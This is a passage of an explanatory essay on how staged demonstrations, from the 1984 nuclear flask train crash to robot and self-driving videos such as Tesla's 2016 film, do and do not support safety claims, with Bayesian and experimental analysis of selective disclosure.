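# Public demonstrations and internal displays as evidence for AI safety claims

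## What public displays are asked to prove

A public demonstration is a performance of a system that someone arranges, or selects from many, to lead an audience to a conclusion. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use demonstrations to support safety claims, statements that a system will not cause a given harm or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Campaigners and safety researchers use them to argue that a system is dangerous. The practice is older than AI. Two deliberate crashes in 1984, one of a train in England and one of an airliner in California, are still useful cases because the engineers published so much of the work behind the pictures.

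### A train and a fuel flask

On 17 July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, crashed an unmanned train into a nuclear fuel flask at 100 mph. A flask is the thick steel container in which the board moved spent reactor fuel by rail for reprocessing. This one weighed 48 tonnes and held steel bars in place of fuel. It lay across a test track in Leicestershire with its lid facing the 140-tonne locomotive, the heaviest that British Rail had in service. Blythe, Hart and colleagues, in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, put the crowd in the grandstands at 2,000, and national television showed the crash live. The locomotive was destroyed. The flask had been pressurised to 0.69 megapascals and lost 0.002 megapascals, a change so small that Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, doubted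 whether the gauge could register it.

Straight after the collision, the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that the public had refused to take the experts' word and had asked for a demonstration. Anyone who still doubted, he said, was "not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002) quote these remarks in *Crash!* from the board's own film. Viewers had seen one flask survive one collision, but Marshall wanted them to conclude that nuclear fuel flasks were safe on a railway that carried about 500 of them a year.

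The board's staff had been more careful in print. The Central Electricity Generating Board's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure and data pack for the day's guests, called the event "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". The board staged the crash because MPs, trade unionists and councillors had worried that the public did not understand its safety record. The brochure also gave the expected result in advance. The flask's containment had stayed intact in every quarter-scale collision. A computer model of an express train hitting a flask at 125 mph had given a peak force about half that of a standard 9-metre drop test.

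That drop test comes from the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which require a flask to withstand a 9-metre fall onto an unyielding target, a shorter fall onto a steel bar, half an hour at 800°C, and immersion in water. The board had carried out the 9-metre drop at full size in March 1984. A flask falling that far lands at only about 30 mph, yet Blythe and colleagues reported a peak force of 75 meganewtons in the drop against 29 in the train crash. The crash, which looked like the worst collision imaginable, was much milder for the flask because a locomotive crumples and pushes the flask along the track, while a rigid anvil does neither.

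The engineering case rested on over a hundred tests, most of which the public never saw. The team dropped model shock absorbers at three scales, then whole flasks at an eighth, a quarter, half and full size, and compared rock, concrete and brickwork as targets. They used the measurements to check a computer model, which could then predict the results of impacts they had not staged. Tso and colleagues recount that when the team tested plate structures that buckle and tear, small versions deformed proportionally less than full-size ones, so a model test could understate the damage to such a part at full size. Television viewers learned nothing of this, or of how a flask behaves in the standard fire, which the board assessed by calculation.

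### Experiments and displays

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins used the flask crash to distinguish experiments from displays, which can look alike on film. An experiment has an uncertain outcome, and it takes people with experience of the work to interpret the result and judge whether the test was fair. A team puts on a display to convince an audience, usually after enough preparation to have little doubt how it will turn out. By that standard the flask crash was a display, and the guest brochure comes close to describing it as one.

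In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins explains why experts struggle to settle arguments about real experiments. Before scientists can tell whether a repeated experiment refutes a finding, they must know that it was done competently, and they can argue about that forever. He calls this the experimenter's regress. People who are far from the work, or who look back on it long afterward, do not see that dispute, so the result looks to them either perfect or plainly wrong.

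The flask crash drew both reactions. A Greenpeace spokesman said in a 1984 LBC/IRN interview, *Nuclear cargo train crash tests fixed*, that the board had rigged its tests. Some thirty years later, Garside's *Operation Smash Hit!*, a post for Britain's National Railway Museum, treated the flask's safety as proved.

The published details support neither view. The data pack lists several changes to the wagon under the flask, including the removal of its brakes and its bogies (the wheel assemblies). A sceptic could call that rigging. The engineers had calculated that the wagon had little effect on the peak force, but viewers could not check the calculation. The flask was also of a new forged design that the board was introducing to replace its original flasks, so the crash was weaker evidence about the originals. On the other hand, the board had committed to a prediction and had one attempt,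 on live television, so it could not have edited out a leak. That risk gives the crash more weight than a film chosen afterwards from many would have.

### An airliner and its fuel

Collins's second case went less smoothly. When an aircraft's fuel tanks burst in a crash, the rushing air shears the fuel into a fine mist that a spark can light. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had spent years working on anti-misting kerosene, jet fuel with an additive called FM-9 that suppresses the mist. On 1 December 1984, the FAA and NASA crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 full of this fuel onto a dry lakebed in California. According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), the aircraft was supposed to slide in straight and level while steel posts cut open its wings but left the fuselage intact. Instead, the left wing hit the ground first, the aircraft swung round, and a post smashed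 into an engine on the right wing. A fireball engulfed the fuselage, and the fire took more than an hour to put out completely.

Eleven months after the crash, about 150 specialists met to discuss it and what to do next, and the FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985) records that they interpreted it differently from onlookers, who would have said that the fuel had failed. Bruce Fenton, the FAA's project engineer for the crash, granted that it had first looked like a failure, but said that careful review of the film had changed that impression. The fireball around the fuselage went out after about eight seconds and left the paint only lightly sooted, and there was no large pool of burning fuel beneath. In his view, burning fuel destroyed the aircraft by getting into the lower fuselage through an open cargo door and the holes that the posts had cut. He thought the first flames probably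 came from oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel whose additive the aircraft's own equipment had already broken down so that the engine could burn it.

Others at the meeting drew different lessons. Neal Blake, a senior FAA engineer, said the agency had judged the protection inadequate as a basis for new rules. A. T. Peacock of the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas urged the FAA not to give up on safety fuels because of an "undesirable perception" of the crash. NASA's own accounts also differ. Hayduk (1986), in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, wrote that the impact was much more severe than planned and that most people considered it unrepresentative of the survivable crashes the fuel was meant for. In a 2009 fact sheet, NASA called the fuel ineffective.

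Here too there was a large body of less visible testing. Yaffee's *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft*, the FAA's summary of the programme, describes over 300 trials on a rig that spilled fuel from a wing into fast-moving air. A 0.3 per cent dose of FM-9 prevented mist fireballs at speeds up to 150 knots. The Boeing was doing about 122 knots when it reached the posts, so speed alone cannot explain the fire. The wrecked engine and the sideways slide are more likely explanations.

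The complaint that the test was unfair has some merit, because the engineers had written down the intended impact beforehand and the aircraft clearly missed it. But real crashes do not follow a plan, and a fuel additive for crashes has to cope with some that go badly. The fire showed, as Fenton conceded, that FM-9 may not prevent a fireball in some accidents. It could not show how many survivable crashes the fuel would make less deadly, but the FAA still cancelled its planned requirement. By then, the airlines' trade association was citing studies that put the cost of the fuel at several times its benefit.

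### Existence claims and rate claims

Fenton's narrow point was an existence claim, a claim that something can happen at least once. One genuine instance proves such a claim. For example, a single genuine recording of a language model writing a working attack on a particular piece of software is enough to show that the model can do it. A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds or fails under stated conditions, and supporting it requires the total number of attempts, the denominator, as well as the number of failures. If a company claims that its driverless taxis injure fewer people per million miles than human drivers do, a film of one smooth ride is almost no evidence for it.

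Most safety claims are rate claims, meaning claims that harm will be rare or absent across all uses of a system. Nobody can film all of those uses. Showing danger is easier, because one bad outcome proves that bad outcomes are possible, though not how common they are.

The flask programme illustrates how much evidence is needed to establish a rate. The guest brochure cited more than 7,000 journeys without a release of radioactivity and gave the rate of serious accidents as about one in ten million years. By a standard statistical rule, if one journey is much like another, 7,000 journeys without a release are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of three releases in 7,000 journeys. At 500 journeys a year, that would mean a release roughly every five years.

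To say anything stronger, the engineers had to study the accidents themselves. They surveyed 1,535 km of routes, collected ten years of accident records and multiplied together the chances of each event that would put a flask in the path of a train. Tso and colleagues estimate one accident as severe as the staged crash every 75,000 years. That is more than a hundred times as frequent as the brochure's "serious accident", but the board left that term undefined, so the two figures may well refer to different events. Readers can also check the printed calculation for mistakes, whereas a film of the crash contains nothing comparable to check. In one step, Tso and colleagues multiply 0.11, 0.44 and 0.5 and print 0.011, when the product is 0.024, so either the printed result or one of the factors is wrong.

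One severe test can reasonably count for more than a single trial. The flask engineers had a tested theory of how thick steel deforms and could rank impacts by peak force, so a flask's survival of a hard impact was evidence that it would survive gentler ones. AI systems lack an agreed scale of this kind. A language model may refuse a blunt request and comply with a politer version, and no accepted theory establishes which wording is the more severe test. A single impressive run is therefore weaker evidence about the next one.

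### From the system to the reader

AI displays take several forms. A demonstration video shows a robot, a vehicle or a program performing a task, and usually comes from the product's maker. In a staged test, researchers build a situation where a model could behave badly and report what it does. A sensor visualization is the picture that software draws on a self-driving car's screen from the objects and paths the car has registered. Crash footage comes from cameras on or near a vehicle, and companies and regulators use it to work out what went wrong. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as intermediate steps before its answer. Some products show the user a shortened, rewritten version instead.

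Every public display goes through five steps. Someone runs a system, a device records it, someone selects what to show, an editor or a program puts the selection in a form people can understand, and a reader draws a conclusion. Care at a later step does not repair a fault at an earlier one. For example, if the system was atypical, even a perfect recording of it does not show how typical systems behave.

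| Step | In the flask crash | How an AI display can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System | The board used a new forged flask on a wagon without brakes or bogies | A person out of sight may be steering a robot that seems to act alone |
| Record | Cameras ran at up to 1,000 frames a second, and the flask carried 24 channels of instruments | The camera may miss the moment when a human steps in to correct the system |
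| Selection | Television showed the crash, while most of the hundred-odd other tests stayed in engineering papers | A company may publish one success and leave out the failed attempts |
| Rendering | The board made a film and a booklet called "The CEGB Proves its Point" | A car's screen may show a crisp outline where the sensors registered something doubtful |
| Reader | Viewers could not tell from the pictures that the 9-metre drop had hit the flask harder | A viewer may take one good run for the usual result |

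## What a selected demonstration can show, and whether viewers allow for it

A successful run is evidence of a good system only if a good system was likelier than a bad one to produce it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Suppose a viewer is unsure whether a household robot is a strong system or a weak one, and then sees a film of it loading a dishwasher. Her odds on the strong system should change as follows:

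odds after the film = odds before the film × P(film | strong) / P(film | weak)

Here P(film | strong) is the probability that this film would have reached the public if the system were strong, and P(film | weak) is the same probability for a weak system. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the film should not change her mind. Two viewers who start from different odds can still agree on the ratio, so it measures what the film itself contributes.

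### One announced success and the best of twenty

Suppose a strong robot loads the dishwasher correctly 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent of the time. The company announces a single attempt, streams it live, and the robot succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75 to 1 in favour of the strong robot. A viewer who began at even odds should now be 83 per cent confident that the robot is strong. If the attempts are independent, five announced successes in a row raise the ratio to about 2,400 to 1.

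Now suppose the company makes 20 attempts in private and publishes one that went well. The film could look identical to the live stream. But a weak robot has only a 0.8²⁰ chance, about 0.012, of failing all 20 times, so it succeeds at least once with probability 0.988. A strong robot is practically certain to succeed at least once. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.01 to 1, and the viewer who began at even odds should move from 50 per cent to 50.3 per cent.

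| Private attempts | Chance that a weak robot succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio for one published success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 1.01 |

A second private attempt removes more than half of what the film adds to the odds. If the team keeps filming until the robot succeeds, both kinds of robot eventually succeed on film, so the ratio is exactly 1.

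A longer highlight reel is still weak evidence if the company can pick from many attempts. A weak robot succeeds at least five times in 20 attempts with probability 0.37, so a reel of five successes picked from 20 attempts favours the strong robot by only about 2.7 to 1. Five successes in five attempts announced in advance would favour it by about 2,400 to 1. Viewers would learn far more from the full tally. Thirteen successes in 20 would favour the strong robot by about 2.3 to 1 and twelve would favour the weak one by about 33 to 1, yet the company could make the same reel from either result.

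The same calculation applies to campaigners who film a system going wrong. A failure in a single attempt announced beforehand would favour, by 16 to 1, the conclusion that the robot is weak. But a strong robot has a 0.64 probability of failing at least once in 20 attempts, so if a critic runs a robot 20 times and publishes only a failure, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1.

Selection weakens the evidence much less when a weak system would almost never succeed. If its chance of success were one in a thousand per attempt, a success selected from 20 attempts would still favour the strong system by about 50 to 1. If its chance were zero, as in an existence claim, one genuine success would prove the claim, however many failures the company had discarded.

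The figure of 2,400 also depends on the five attempts being independent, which they often aren't in demonstrations. A weak robot might always succeed in a fifth of kitchens and never in the others, while a strong one always succeeds in 95 per cent of them. Five successes in one kitchen would then be no stronger evidence than one, because a robot that succeeds once in a kitchen always succeeds there. If the company tried several kitchens before choosing where to film, the ratio drops further, even if it then announces every run in advance.

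### What a run without failures can prove

If a company hides nothing and its system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial gets through all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is less than 5 per cent.

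This is the rule of three, which also limited what 7,000 flask journeys without a release could prove. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged it on surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They credited the formula to the statistician Hanley and recommended it for series of more than 30. For shorter series the exact equation is better, and by that equation 20 flawless demonstrations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. By the rule of three, a faultless 30-mile drive, filmed without a cut, is compatible with a failure rate as high as one every ten miles.

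The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit, and people who treat it as a best estimate can overestimate the failure rate. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after *n* clean trials is about 1/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that using upper limits to be conservative may backfire in further calculations. It recommends putting everything known about the system into the starting probabilities and carrying the full range of uncertainty through those calculations. Little may be known about a new AI system, in which case the estimate depends mostly on the number of trials.

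The best-known use of this reasoning for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

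That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If people do die, Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent. They would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving that a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers is safer. Testing for more common harms takes far less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

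Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to establish a death rate before putting cars on sale. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has built up its mileage largely by carrying passengers, and reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Its record includes injuries, so the clean-run formula does not apply to them, but the comparison with human drivers strongly favours Waymo. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Deaths alone are rarer and harder to assess. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would only put an upper bound of 1.11 per 100 million miles on the death rate, slightly above the human figure that RAND used.

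All of these calculations treat miles as roughly interchangeable. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post (Jones, 2025), quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who endorsed the RAND conclusion but pointed out that it assumes neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the same problem with Waymo's figures in an interview with Sataua (2026) for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, saying that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the old miles are partly evidence about a different car. In the extreme case where each update made earlier experience irrelevant and Waymo updated every 10 million miles, a record of no deaths since the last update would only put an upper limit on the death rate of 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Real updates presumably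 leave most of the driving behaviour unchanged, so the old miles are still some evidence, but how much can't be determined from the total mileage.

Driving conditions also matter. The human benchmark behind the 95 per cent figure excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into an active construction closure. The company said nobody was hurt. The ban is consistent with the cars' record on city streets, which is weak evidence of how they handle a freeway construction zone.

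### Choosing the best K of N

Mileage totals include the bad miles, but economists have a general model for cases where the person presenting the evidence picks it. Paul Milgrom set out the basic form in 1981, and Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, adapted it for a laboratory experiment. A sender knows the true state of affairs and holds N pieces of genuine evidence about it. She can choose up to K of them to show to a receiver, who then acts, but she cannot forge evidence. The receiver wants his action to match the truth, while the sender wants it to be as high as possible whatever the truth is.

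In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues study, a sender with N pieces of evidence shows the K best, though she may leave out any of those that are as bad as evidence can be. The receiver expects this, so he assumes that whatever she left out is no better than the worst piece she showed. Farina and colleagues measure how much he learns by the correlation between the truth and his action. With N fixed, he learns more as K rises. If the sender can show everything, he learns more as N grows. But with K fixed, the correlation eventually falls to zero as N grows, because even a sender with a bad product will almost surely have K pieces of the best kind. The dishwasher film, with its single published success, is a case of K = 1.

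A demonstration does not always become less informative as the company gets more attempts to choose from. More attempts make it easier for a bad product to look like a good one, but they also make a mediocre display stronger evidence against the product. If a company could choose from ten attempts and still shows a clumsy one, the other nine were probably no better. Viewers can therefore sometimes learn more when the company has a moderate amount of choice than when it has none.

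The result falls to zero under two assumptions. The first is that every product, however bad, has some chance of yielding the best kind of evidence. This fails when a weak system cannot do the task at all. The second is that evidence comes in a limited number of grades. Farina and colleagues note that when the quality of evidence varies continuously, more choice makes the best piece steadily more informative under some conditions. For example, a robot's fastest lap time out of 50 might still distinguish a fast robot from a slow one, even if a film of one completed lap would not.

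### How senders chose and how receivers discounted

To see whether people behave this way, Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The students played 30 rounds in pairs of a sender and a receiver, and the pairs changed every round. The sender privately learned whether an urn was red or yellow, which were equally likely, and saw N balls that a computer had drawn from it. Each ball had a grade from A to D. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were As and 10 per cent were Ds. In a yellow urn, 10 per cent were As and 45 per cent were Ds. The sender could show the receiver at most K of the N balls, and the receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more, on average, for accurate guesses, while senders earned more the higher the guess was. K was 1 or 3, N was equal to K, 10 or 50, and both players knew both numbers. After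 each round, both players saw the urn's colour and all N balls. The results come from the last 15 rounds.

Senders were highly selective about which balls they showed. When they had only as many balls as they were allowed to show, they showed about two thirds of them and kept back many of the bad ones. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they used at least 95 per cent of their allowance and showed mostly As and Bs. More than half of the senders followed the fully selective strategy in at least four rounds out of five.

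With K = 3 and N = 50, the researchers classed 17 per cent of senders as "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. They averaged 51 points a round, against 65 for senders who stayed close to the selective strategy. Because of them, the messages were more informative than the theory predicted.

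Receivers became more sceptical as N grew. When the sender had only one ball, a single A multiplied the odds of a red urn by 4.5, nearly the same ratio as for the announced dishwasher run. The correct guess for the probability of a red urn was then 0.82, which was also the receivers' average guess. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, a yellow urn would also have supplied an A more than 99 per cent of the time. The correct guess would have been 0.50 if all senders had picked their best ball. Some did not, so the regression estimates put it nearer 0.55, but receivers guessed 0.64.

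Farina and colleagues compared these reactions with those of an ideal receiver who knew how the senders in each version of the game had behaved. For messages of equal quality, real receivers lowered their guesses by about two thirds as much as the ideal receiver in three of the four versions with selection, and by four fifths as much in the other, where senders showed 3 balls out of 10. The table below shows how over-optimistic their guesses remained. In the average grade, an A counts as 4 and a D as 1. A ball that the sender could have shown but did not counts as a D.

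| K | N | Average grade shown | Excess optimism (points out of 100) | Correlation between guess and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.31 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.63 | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 3.61 | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.27 | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.24 | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 3.54 | 12.1 | 0.15 |

Receivers were too optimistic even when senders could not choose which balls to show, largely because they were not skeptical enough of senders who showed nothing. Their errors were about as large when they saw balls selected from many. Senders with many balls almost always showed a selection, so the total distortion was usually larger in those versions. The only version with real selection but modest optimism was 3 balls out of 10, where the gap of 5.3 points is not clearly different from zero.

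The bottom row is the most relevant to a company with a large archive of recordings. Receivers who saw three pieces of evidence instead of one were much better informed when N was 10, but not when N was 50. Real receivers reached a correlation of 0.15, while an ideal receiver reading the same messages would have reached 0.39, mostly because of the senders who would not mislead.

### When the missing evidence does not come to mind

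People may discount too little because they know that evidence is missing but find it hard to correct for, or because they don't think about the missing evidence at all. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

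In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers would give 130. The mean answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group where the screen also displayed a 70 for each missing number.

That middling average combines two extremes. Among participants who answered consistently, 87 per cent corrected either fully or not at all. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not help. Enke then made the arithmetic harder without making the missing numbers any harder to infer, and more people ignored them. When he added an on-screen reminder of the numbers they could not see, neglect fell by about half. Both results suggest that many people had never thought of the missing evidence. This is discouraging for viewers of a demonstration,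 because a good film gives them plenty to look at and so may keep them from thinking about what was left out.

In another experiment the error disappeared. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant an urn in which 10, 40 or 60 per cent of the balls were red, with equal chances. In each of ten periods a computer drew five balls and showed every red one, but showed each blue one with a probability of only 10 per cent. The balls shown from an urn with 40 per cent red balls would therefore be about 87 per cent red. One group knew the exact rule, a second knew only that they would not see every draw, and a third heard nothing about missing draws.

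Participants who knew the exact rule guessed the highest rate, 60 per cent red, 31.3 per cent of the time, close to the correct share of one third. The group with the vague warning guessed it 53.1 per cent of the time, and the group with no warning 56.6 per cent. All three groups were about equally confident, and grew more confident over the periods, even though the two less informed groups often saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn was more than 60 per cent red. The most reflective participants were, if anything, more likely to reason as if the sample were random, and training in statistics did not prevent this mistake.

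Knowing the exact selection rule does not always lead people to allow for it, as Enke's participants had already shown. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, found the same in an investment game. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and each investor saw only one of the dice. Investors could also see the results of earlier projects, but only those that someone had chosen to fund. They had a full description of how this record arose and still became too optimistic. The error was smaller in a simpler version of the game but did not disappear. It grew when Barron and colleagues replaced one in three human players with a computer that invested without bias. The computer funded better projects, so the visible record looked better and misled the naive players more.

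These results probably differ because the corrections take different amounts of work. López-Pérez and colleagues asked people to choose among three possible rates under a rule that fits in one sentence. The investors had to work out what other people must have seen before deciding to invest. López-Pérez and colleagues expected exact information to help only when the inference was easy.

### Viewers who do not know N

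The public rarely knows how many attempts lie behind a company's film. Farina and colleagues told their receivers this number, N, so that any mistake would come from bad reasoning about selection rather than a wrong guess about N. They also worked out a simple version of the theory in which N varies at random and only the sender knows it. The main predictions held, but they did not test that version on people.

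A viewer who doesn't know N can average over the possibilities. If she thinks the dishwasher film is equally likely to be the only attempt or the best of 20, a weak robot would produce a successful film with probability 0.59, halfway between 0.20 and 0.988, and a strong one with probability 0.975. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, much closer to the selected case than to the announced one. Even a moderate suspicion of selection should therefore remove most of the evidential value of a success, but few viewers are likely to do this calculation.

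The two less informed groups in the study by López-Pérez and colleagues most closely match such viewers, and they treated the display almost as if nobody had selected it. There is also some support from outside the urn games. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Koehler and Mercer, in which both novices and experts failed to allow for selection when fund companies advertised only their best-performing funds.

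Laboratory games could also exaggerate the problem. Urns and lettered balls give people little reason for suspicion, while most adults know that advertisers flatter their products. A buyer can sometimes try the product, read reviews or wait for a competitor to complain. But the receivers at Columbia and New York University saw every ball the sender had left out, round after round, and still discounted too little, whereas people who watch a robot video almost never see the failed takes. The meaning of N is also less clear outside the laboratory, because engineers often change the system between takes. A company might honestly describe the final take as the first attempt with the final version.

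The gap of 5 to 12 points depends on the mix of balls in the urns and on what the players knew, so it can't be used to estimate how far AI demonstrations mislead the public. The direction of the error is much better supported, because it recurs across experiments with different tasks and participants. For real films, which companies stage and edit in many ways, the most useful finding may be the comparison between vague and exact warnings. A caption that reads "one success in 20 attempts" would give viewers the number they need to allow for the selection. A caption that reads "selected footage" tells them about as much as the vaguely warned group knew, and that group did only slightly better than people who had no warning.

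## How capability videos are staged, edited and labelled

Viewers of a capability video don't know how many attempts were made or how the video was staged and edited. Before filming, a producer chooses the task, prepares the location and decides how much help the system will get. After someone picks the best take, an editor may cut it, speed it up and add captions. Even if a company disclosed every failed take, viewers could still have a false idea of what the system did by itself.

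### Task, setting and rehearsal

A robot that can do a backflip may struggle to pick up a can of Coke. People tend to judge a robot's task by how hard it would be for a person, so a feat that looks hard can mislead them into assuming the robot can also do tasks that look easy. In February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins, jumps and backflips alongside human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing. Nobody was steering them, but Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, argued that the routine was little evidence of whether such robots could do useful work. A dance floor is predictable, while a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all respond differently to a hand.

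In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent said that Nvidia's director of robotics uses the phrase "blind gymnast" for a robot that performs its moves perfectly but can't adapt to the room it is in.

A successful demonstration in one setting does not show that a robot will work in another. Understanding AI reports that many past demonstrations were so brittle that a change of lighting could make them fail. Roboticists at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 therefore admired a robot from the company Generalist that took a phone out of its box and put it back. Generalist said it had prepared for only a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall.

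The performance in a capability video sometimes depends on equipment installed in the room. In a 2012 post on his robotics site Hizook, the engineer Travis Deyle discussed popular films of small drones flying in formation at the University of Pennsylvania. The drones relied on a system of 20 infrared cameras around the room, which cost between $20,000 and $50,000. Deyle had had to explain to disappointed people that their own $300 drones could not do the same.

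When a robot has rehearsed a task, its success is weaker evidence that it can do tasks it hasn't practised. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks for robots, such as peeling an orange. Within four months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its staff had repeatedly steered a robot through each task to produce training data, including 176 successful examples of turning a sock inside out. Even then, the robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. This was still real progress, but a video showing only the successful attempts would hide both the failures and the training examples.

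### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a film, just under four minutes long, of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. In an opening caption, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and added, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

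In 2022, Ashok Elluswamy became the first Tesla employee to confirm how the company had made the film. He was answering questions under oath from lawyers for the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who had died in a 2018 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Elluswamy was by then the director of Autopilot software. In 2016 he had been an engineer on the team, and he sat in the back of the car during filming, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

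According to Elluswamy's testimony, which Reuters described in a report carried by Claims Journal, the team made the film at Musk's request. It chose the route in advance and used a 3D map of it. Drivers took over from the car during test runs, and a car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody at the wheel. When the lawyers asked whether the film showed what Autopilot could do in the cars then on sale, Elluswamy said it did not.

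Because of the map, the drive was evidence about one route, not roads in general. The takeovers show that a clean run was not the usual result, and Tesla's own figures give some idea of how unusual it was. Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* cites a report in which Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its test cars had driven 550 autonomous miles in 2016, with 168 disengagements, or occasions when the car stopped driving itself. Electrek says all those miles were driven in the few weeks before the film.

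That is one disengagement every 3.3 miles. If disengagements had occurred at random, a five-mile drive would have had a 22 per cent chance of avoiding them all, and five attempts would have produced at least one clean drive about 70 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because the real disengagements probably clustered at awkward junctions and the software presumably improved between runs. But it suggests that a team with a few weeks to spare could film a faultless drive by a car that usually needed help.

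Discarding a failed take is different from cutting an intervention out of the take that viewers see. If Tesla had joined the good parts of several drives, the film would not have proved that the car had completed the route even once. Nothing in the testimony suggests that Tesla did this, and it repeated the run to get one without an intervention. Electrek calls the film unedited, but The Autopian, a car website, describes cuts between cameras and sped-up sections. The running time supports The Autopian's description, because the car would have had to average 48 mph past stop signs and traffic lights to cover even three miles in 3 minutes 45 seconds.

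Elluswamy's defence was that Tesla had intended to show what it could build into the system, not "what was available for customers in 2016". Electrek largely agreed, arguing that the car had driven the route by itself, that Tesla was showing its plans, and that by 2023 a customer's car with the company's Full Self-Driving Beta software could do the same drive.

Filming a prototype is reasonable, and the film does show that a specially prepared car could drive a mapped route. But the caption and Musk's tweet used the present tense and mentioned neither a prototype nor a map. The hardest claim to defend is that the man at the wheel was there only for legal reasons. He may have done nothing in the published take, but drivers had to take over on other runs, so he was also there for safety. Huang's lawyer told Reuters that showing the film without a disclaimer was "obviously misleading", and California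 later ruled against Tesla over its marketing of driver assistance. The disengagement figures became public in 2017, but in a regulatory filing that few of the film's viewers would ever see.

### Playback speed and Google's Gemini video

Speeding up a film hides how long a system takes, and often its hesitations too. One of Deyle's examples was a film from the University of California, Berkeley, of a robot folding towels, played at 50 times real speed. The film's title gave the speed, but the technology site CNET still reported that the robot could fold up to 25 towels a minute. It took 20 to 25 minutes per towel, so CNET was wrong by a factor of at least 500. For some systems, the delay itself affects safety. A car at 30 mph travels about 27 metres in the two seconds that an editor might trim from a slow reaction.

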